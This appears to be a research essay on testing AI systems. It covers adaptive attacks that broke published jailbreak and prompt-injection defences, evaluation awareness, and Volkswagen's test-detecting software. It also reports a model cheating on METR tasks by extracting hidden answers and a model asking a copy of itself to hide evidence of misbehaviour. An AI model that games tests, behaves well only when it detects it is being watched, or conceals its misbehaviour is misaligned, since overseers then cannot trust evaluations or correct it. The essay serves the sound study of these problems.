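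The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes in the department's assessment, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic problems in how it represented terrorists. Five members of the review committee explained the last objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if estimating the chance of an earthquake. In a draft of its report, the committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted models that calculate which action would best serve the terrorists' aims.

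An attacker's choice depends on the defence and on information that the defender may not have. This is a stronger objection to assigning probabilities to attacks than the example Parnell and colleagues give of September 11, 2001. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda's choice of target and of weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. But a forecast can be sound even if it gives each plot a tiny probability, as it would if one of 10,000 equally likely plots were certain to happen.

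Brown and Cox (2011) made that argument with invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns of the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting a strong defence, and the bottom two because they seem too difficult. The attacker then carries out the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker learned of it.

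Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example, attack A succeeds with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can afford to protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. B looks like the attacker's better choice, so a conventional analysis puts all the protection on B. But the attacker may investigate before choosing. The expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, depend on what the attacker can find out:

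| What the attacker learns first | All protection on B | Protection split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, the attacker switches to A after learning that B would fail. In the third, the attacker acts only if success is certain, and picks A if both would work. Brown and Cox call the set of attack probabilities that fit the defender's knowledge an "uncertainty set". They recommend the choice whose worst case over that set is least bad, which here is splitting the protection. This is the same step as replacing one distribution D with every distribution an attacker can produce.

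Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. In Brown and Cox's last example, 46% of past type A attacks had succeeded and 11% of type B, so the defender strengthens the protection against A. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks, and unskilled attackers nearly all of the type B attacks. Skilled attackers had succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, and unskilled attackers in 5% and 10%. If the stronger protection drove both groups from A to B, their success rates would roughly double. A developer who strengthens a model only against the attacks that succeeded most often last year could make the same mistake.

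In a reply to the committee's draft, DHS (2008) argued that its experts had already considered the terrorists' intelligence and aims when they chose their probabilities. It added that a simpler decision analysis run alongside the main model had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. DHS also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists who always know which choices will do the most harm, when even the US government could not always predict the consequences of an attack after a decade of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would need to represent what terrorists believe, and DHS said the data for this did not exist.

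Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, also defended using probabilities, while accepting that terrorists may adapt to defences. Brown and Cox replied that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" if the terrorists know things that the analysts don't.

DHS was right that an all-knowing attacker is an exaggeration. Planning for one amounts to setting no limit on M. But DHS's reply depends on the attacker having poor information and little chance to learn more. A terrorist group can hardly rehearse an epidemic, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can send a prompt, read the output and try something else a few seconds later. The reply is therefore much less reassuring for the developer of a language model.

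### Published defences under adaptive attack

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations measured how much this ability to try again matters by attacking 12 published defences (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Some of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks, and others aim to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read.

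Developers usually test such defences against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack designed for another purpose. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Programs generated attacks and revised them based on the results, and more than 500 people tried to do the same in an online contest. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

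| How the defence works | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | over 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that attackers aren't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

The originally reported success rates for attackers were near zero for most of the 12 defences. Attacks from a standard list had succeeded 2% of the time against one of the specially trained models, and the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. Human contestants produced 265 successful attacks against one defence that relied on extra instructions and 178 against another. On a selected group of test cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants collectively succeeded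 every time. That comparison favours the humans because it compares many people's combined results with one program's.

The original tests were therefore clean searches with a small r. Nasr and colleagues write that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that in a good evaluation the evaluators try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

These results don't show how much computing power the attacks needed. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of it, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. The success rates can't be compared between defences, since the benchmarks differed. The study dates from October 2025, so its percentages may not hold for newer models and defences.

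Attacks also make automatic grading less reliable. Nasr and colleagues warn that graders are models too, and unusual text can fool them. A search that keeps whatever the grader scores as a success may collect the grader's mistakes. An attacker who wants to escape notice can look for harmful replies that the grader passes. The earlier calculation for random samples assumed that a grader catches a fixed share s of the failures, but for these replies s may be close to zero.

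### What could limit M

M is enormous when an attacker can type anything into a chat box. If a message of 100 tokens has ten equally likely choices at each position, each possible message has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in ordinary use. An attacker who deliberately sends one of them makes it 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. A useful limit on M therefore requires something that restricts what the attacker can send.

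A limit on the number of attempts works against an attacker who can only collect n prompts at random from ordinary use and submit the most promising one. The probability that a given prompt x is among the n is at most n · D(x). So however the attacker chooses among them, no prompt becomes more than n times as likely as it is in ordinary use, and M is at most n.

It does not hold for an attacker who writes new prompts. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated attack that makes 256,000 queries to produce one string of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such strings. If all were equally likely in ordinary use, the attack would reach an M of 10¹⁰⁰ after 256,000 attempts, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. A provider can count the queries to its own service but not those an attacker makes while practising on a similar model elsewhere. Once someone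 has published a successful prompt, another attacker needs only one attempt to use it.

Restricting access gives firmer limits if the restriction is enforced by ordinary software that engineers can inspect. A stranger who can only send email to a bank's assistant cannot alter the bank's instructions or the files on its disk. But M is still unlimited for the text of the email. Keeping a defence secret restricts an attacker less. Against one of the defences with a hidden check, automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how the defence worked, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

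The work an attack requires limits attackers too, but a developer can rarely say with confidence how much is needed. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than any existing technology can provide. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours, which they don't consider secure. A developer who has trained a model to refuse harmful requests has no comparable calculation of the work an attacker would need. The price of that work also changes as computing gets cheaper and attackers get better tools.

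A filter might reject unusual inputs before they reach the model. Suppose that only a share η of the attacker's inputs are more than M times as likely as in ordinary use. Even if all of those cause a failure, the total failure rate is at most

M · p + η.

With M = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁹, a filter that kept η to one in a million would give a bound of two in a million. The filters in Nasr and colleagues' study fell far short of this. Attackers beat three of the four more than 90% of the time, often with text that contained nothing obviously harmful. Filters strict enough to catch such text would have blocked many more innocent messages, and the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

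Measurements can show that M is large but not that it is small. If an attack raises the failure rate from 1% to 95%, M is at least 95 relative to the inputs that produced the 1% rate. A more successful attack would raise this lower bound, but no number of unsuccessful attacks would establish the true M.

### Guarantees for every input in a region

A developer can also limit the attacker by distance, without any assumption about likelihood. Suppose an ordinary input x turns up and the attacker may change it to any x′ in some neighbourhood N(x), such as all versions of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. The failure rate under attack is then

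Σ D(x) · (the largest q(x′) for any x′ in N(x)).

If someone has proved that the system doesn't fail anywhere in N(x) for 95% of ordinary inputs x, this attacker can succeed on at most 5% of ordinary inputs, regardless of their skill or how many attempts they get.

Proofs that small text classifiers tolerate synonym swaps are guarantees of this kind. A sentence of 20 words with ten options for each word has 10²⁰ versions, and one proof can cover all of them. But if each word is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of the same length, so the proof covers only one in every 10⁸⁰. The proof also stops applying if an attacker adds a single sentence.

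An ordinary filter can give a guarantee over a much larger set of inputs if the attacker can only add text at the end. Suppose a filter correctly flags a harmful request, and the attacker tries to disguise the request by adding up to 20 tokens after it. The developer runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each of the 20 versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of those 21 versions is the original request, so 21 runs of the filter are enough to guarantee that none of the about 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings can hide it.

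The guarantee doesn't hold against other attacks. If the attacker can insert 20 tokens anywhere in a request of 100 tokens, the developer has to try removing every possible set of 20 from the resulting 120, and there are about 3 × 10²² such sets. Each extra version also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt. Removing tokens doesn't help if the attacker rewords the request. The guarantee also covers only requests that the filter flags in their plain form, and the developer has to run tests to estimate how many it flags.

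Training has a similar limitation. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack they searched for.

A sandbox can protect a far larger region, because it checks the assistant's commands rather than the prompts. If the sandbox blocks every deletion outside the working folder, q(x) is zero for every input, and the sum Σ A(x) · q(x) is zero whichever distribution the attacker produces, so M no longer matters. Attackers then have to find an error in the sandbox.

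### Whether attackers' limits make sampling useful

Some people conclude that sampling is suitable only where nobody is trying to cause a failure. In an online discussion, an advocate of formal verification accepted that tests give real statistical bounds when the test distribution matches actual use. But he argued that attackers look for the strange cases that statistics leave out, such as an input so long that it overflows the memory set aside for it. Skilled attackers have been fairly rare, but he expected AI systems to give teenagers the same skills. He concluded that all software and hardware will need proofs of correctness, with testing as an aid during development.

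The opposing view is that real attackers have limited resources, so a claim about attackers with stated means can be useful. Cryptographers usually define security this way, against every attacker whose computing power stays within a stated limit. Insisting on proofs for everything could also leave most systems with no assurance at all. The advocate of formal verification was answering an engineer who pointed out that, even in chip design, people can formally verify only small parts of today's designs. The engineer expected AI capabilities to advance faster than proof methods, and so wanted better testing.

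The defenders of bounded claims are right in principle, but they need a reason to believe the bound. Cryptographers base theirs on problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve quickly for decades. A developer who assumes that M is a million because attackers seem unlikely to do better is guessing, and published defences based on more careful guesses have failed.

Some situations do supply a reason. Suppose a bank's assistant reads messages from customers, and a dishonest employee wants it to make a mistake. The employee can send the assistant any one of 1,000 genuine messages but can't edit them. By the argument about picking from n prompts, M is at most 1,000. If the bank has run 3 million random messages without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the ordinary failure rate is below one in a million, and therefore that the employee's chance of success is below one in 1,000.

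Sampling is less helpful when the limit comes from a short list of permitted inputs. Suppose strangers can only submit forms, and every possible form makes up at least one in a million of those the bank ordinarily receives. Then M is at most a million, and so is the number of different forms. If the assistant always gives the same response to the same form, the bank can test each form once, which takes far fewer runs than the 3 billion random trials needed for a bound of 0.001.

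A free-text email from a stranger is the hardest case, because M has no useful limit and the regions that proofs can cover are too small. The bank would do better to restrict what the assistant can do after reading such an email, for example by having separate software block each payment until a person approves it.

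## When the tested system behaves differently under test

Attackers look for unusual inputs, but testers can also miss failures on ordinary ones if a system behaves differently when it appears to be under test. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they were running.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. Two of the cars, later identified as Volkswagens, also went through the standard test in a California laboratory, where both emitted nitrogen oxides below the US limit. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, even though the road tests started with warm engines, which normally pollute less.

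Software in some Volkswagen cars turned their emission controls fully on only during tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016.

In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published speed profile. The main US test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues took the engine software apart for *How They Did It* and found that it compared the distance covered so far with the profiles of known tests. If the drive matched none of them, the software cut back some of the emission controls. Four versions of the software, apparently from December 2014, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, because a driver does not need to steer on rollers. The EPA's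 violation notice, as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, also lists air pressure among the inputs.

A system can behave differently under test if signs of the test can reach it and affect what it does. This can happen in physical systems, such as cars, as well as in artificial ones. Engineers wrote the car's rule on purpose, but a language model could acquire a similar rule in training without anyone intending it, because developers can penalise misbehaviour only where they see it.

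### How far test and use can differ

Suppose that half of all sessions are tests, and that a detector classifies each session as test or use based on everything that reaches the system during it. The best possible detector has accuracy a, where guessing would give 0.5. Let p_T be the system's failure rate in tests and p_U its failure rate in use.

The system itself can serve as a detector. Run it on each input, and guess "use" if it fails and "test" if it passes. This is right for a share p_U of the inputs from use and a share 1 − p_T of the inputs from tests, so its accuracy is

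½ · p_U + ½ · (1 − p_T) = ½ + ½ · (p_U − p_T).

No detector is more accurate than a, so

p_U − p_T ≤ 2a − 1.

Swapping the two guesses gives the same limit on how much more often the system can fail in tests. The limit applies whether the difference comes from a planted rule, from training or from chance, as long as the system can learn about the test only through its inputs.

At a = 0.51, tests are almost indistinguishable from use, and the bound is 2 percentage points, which still allows 2,000 extra failures in every 100,000 sessions. Calculator hacking, the misbehaviour that OpenAI's simulation underestimated most for GPT-5.4, occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. So even tests this realistic can't rule out rare failures that occur only in use.

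The gap between the failure rates in tests and in use can be as large as the bound. Suppose that one in 100 real sessions, but no test, takes place on a computer with files more than ten years old, and that tests and use are otherwise identical. The best detector guesses "use" when there are old files and "test" otherwise. Its accuracy is ½ · 0.01 + ½ · 1 = 0.505, which gives a bound of 1 percentage point. If the file assistant deletes the wrong files in exactly the sessions with old files, it fails in 1,000 of 100,000 real sessions and in no tests.

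In practice nobody knows a, because nobody has the best possible detector. A detector that succeeds shows that the tests are recognisable, but when one fails, a better one might still succeed. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled real and simulated conversations as tests at rates only 0.26 percentage points apart. Even if no better detector existed, the bound would allow a gap of 260 failures in 100,000, about seven times the rate of calculator hacking.

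Guaranteeing that the failure rates in testing and in use differ by less than 1 in 100,000 would require that no detector can tell test sessions from real ones with accuracy above 0.500005. Measuring even one detector's accuracy that precisely would take about 40 billion sessions. By the rule of three, 300,000 real sessions without a failure would show directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in use is below 1 in 100,000.

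### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which came from tests. Their main score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

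The AUROC scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its others. A score of 0.89 implies that some cut-off would classify at least 76% of cases correctly, given equal numbers of each kind. For tests like these, the bound on the gap is then at least 53 percentage points, so it rules out very little.

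The measurement has weaknesses. Questions that bring out one model's awareness can work badly on another, so Li and colleagues chose them separately for each model. The writing style of the model in the transcript also affects the ratings. All the judges rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation. A model that hid its awareness would get a low score, because the method assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

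Many tests are easy to spot. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the detector relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They found such statements in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) and in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning of any kind about oversight, which they call metagaming, appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

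Developers now report such figures themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

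A model may have recognised a test even if its replies don't mention it. Heidari and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to calculate a direction in each model's activations that separated the two situations. At the best layer of each network, this direction distinguished ordinary conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The signal along this direction also barely predicted which replies would show awareness, with rank correlations below 0.19.

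The developers of a model called Beam compared how often it mentioned being tested during safety tests and during deployment, and found similar rates except in the jailbreak tests. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while it was working on the original prompt.

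### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. Suppose that it takes a share t of tests and a share u of real sessions to be tests. Suppose also that it fails at rate p₀ when it takes a session to be real and at rate p₁ when it takes it to be a test, and that recognition has nothing else to do with how hard the case is. Then

p_U − p_T = (t − u) · (p₀ − p₁).

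The first factor measures recognition and the second measures its effect on behaviour. If either is zero, the failure rate in tests equals the rate in real use. If t is 0.99, u is 0.05, p₀ is one in 1,000 and p₁ is zero, then every 100,000 sessions produce 1 failure in tests and 95 in real use.

The second factor can be negative. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences. A test can therefore also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

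Measuring the second factor requires changing the model's belief about the situation while keeping everything else the same. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that special training cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's model o3 from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert rule-breaking less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model is used outside tests.

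Researchers can also alter a model's activations while it runs, a technique called steering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can improve its behaviour in tests, though steering may also change other things about the model.

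Others think that the effect is small so far, and that most current models recognise tests but don't use that knowledge strategically. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises a study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they didn't. The difference exceeded 1% in only five models. The paper also describes a study which found that models' stated awareness of being tested had a limited effect on their behaviour.

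The evidence supports that view for common behaviours but is much weaker for rare ones, such as deleting someone's home folder. A study that can't detect differences smaller than one percentage point could miss almost 1,000 extra failures in 100,000 sessions. The newest models are also the best at recognising tests, so an effect that was small in older models may be larger in them.

### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

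METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
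|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting the attempts as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that real work would offer the same shortcuts, but a real project rarely has a hidden answer to extract. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

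More trials would not have helped, because the uncertainty was about what the model's behaviour in the test implied for its behaviour elsewhere. Cheating does not prove evaluation awareness, since METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. However, METR did observe the model reasoning about the test environment.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and attempts to hide it, the same monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't tell these cases apart.

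A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could bring the detection rate r, from the earlier calculation for a clean search, close to zero for every test it can recognise.

### Hidden triggers and the theory of defence

A model that fails only in real use has one kind of hidden trigger, an input feature that switches the model to different behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a trigger that no feasible test will detect.

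That result concerns finding the trigger in advance. A defender may have an easier task, which is to notice the trigger when it arrives. Paul Christiano and colleagues analysed this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a theoretical paper from 2024. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
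3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives an input and either the original function or the altered one, and has to say whether the input is a trigger for that function.

The defender can win if functions of the given kind are easy to learn from examples. The defender labels n random inputs using the received function and trains a fresh copy on them. The chance that the examples include any altered output is at most n · ε, which is 0.1% for 10,000 examples and an ε of one in ten million. The copy therefore nearly always learns the original behaviour, so if it disagrees with the received function about the new input, that input is probably a trigger.

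This works only because the attacker cannot choose the trigger. A copy that is right on 99% of random inputs has a 99% chance of being right on a random trigger, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that the copy gets wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also prove that if a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no fast defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. That class includes large neural networks, but the theorem doesn't imply that the networks ordinary training produces are among the hard cases.

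Some functions fall between these extremes and are easier to defend than to learn. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. An attacker who wants to change the output on very few inputs has to use a branch that very few inputs reach. The defender can follow the new input through the tree and become suspicious if it ends up on such a branch. The defender only has to inspect the function's structure, not learn the function first.

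None of these defences is ready for a large language model. A copy trained on examples would disagree with the original on far more inputs than one in ten million, so nearly all of its alarms would be false. Nobody has yet found anything in a large network that corresponds to the rare branch of a decision tree. The theory does show that triggers nobody can find in advance may still be detectable while the system is running.

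### Realistic tests, internal evidence and measurement in use

More realistic tests reduce t, the share of tests that a model recognises. Replaying real conversations does this far better than writing artificial ones, but some clues may remain. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of conversations with newly generated ones, the original model's style still affected whether judges took the conversations for tests.

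The accuracy bound is too loose for rare failures, but developers can get a better one by including copies of real sessions among the tests. Suppose one test in ten is an exact copy of a randomly chosen real session. Every input is then at most ten times as likely in use as in tests. By the same argument that limits an attacker with a bounded M, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the failure rate in tests. In the example of the old files, about one test in 1,000 would take place on a computer with such files, so a large enough set of tests would reveal the failures. However, the copies have to be exact, including the disk and the results of every command. They also can't cover situations that have not yet arisen.

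Evidence from inside the system revealed the details of Volkswagen's software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for code that compares a drive with stored profiles. It took less than two minutes per version on average and flagged 406 of 926 versions. The program would not have found every kind of cheating. For example, it did not look for timers, and the researchers discovered the one used in a Fiat model by hand.

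Language models have no such code to search for. Heidari and colleagues found activation directions that separate tests from use, but only roughly, and at some layers these did worse than chance. Steering is more promising. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to Python code only when the model was being tested. Steering the model towards its behaviour in deployment reduced this habit. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know which habit to look for, as these researchers did.

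A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but it is useful only while it reflects the model's actual intentions. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalize its models in training for what they write in their reasoning, because doing so could teach them to hide those intentions.

Measuring a system during real use avoids the problem of it recognising a test, and captures the behaviour that matters. Road tests revealed Volkswagen's emissions before anyone outside the industry understood the software. Similarly, OpenAI found incidents by monitoring its own staff's use of models, then shared them with METR. They included attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

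Testers can still make this kind of measurement too narrow. After the scandal, Britain tested cars on the road but concentrated on finding a device identical to Volkswagen's. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the original road study, objected that a car could sense many other things, such as its satellite navigation signal or whether its rear wheels were turning. It also noted that nearly all the road tests in three national programmes took place in winter. High emissions could therefore mean either that the software had recognised a real road or that it reduced emission controls in cold weather.

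The greater drawback is that real failures harm people before anyone counts them. The first affected Volkswagens were from model year 2009, but the EPA did not issue its notice of violation until September 2015. A developer can limit the harm by first releasing a model to a small group in a sandbox, with a program that records every attempt to delete a file outside the working folder. If 300,000 sessions pass without an attempt, the rate is below 1 in 100,000 for similar users. The sandbox has to stay in place afterwards, because a model that reacts to signs of being monitored may also react when the monitoring stops.
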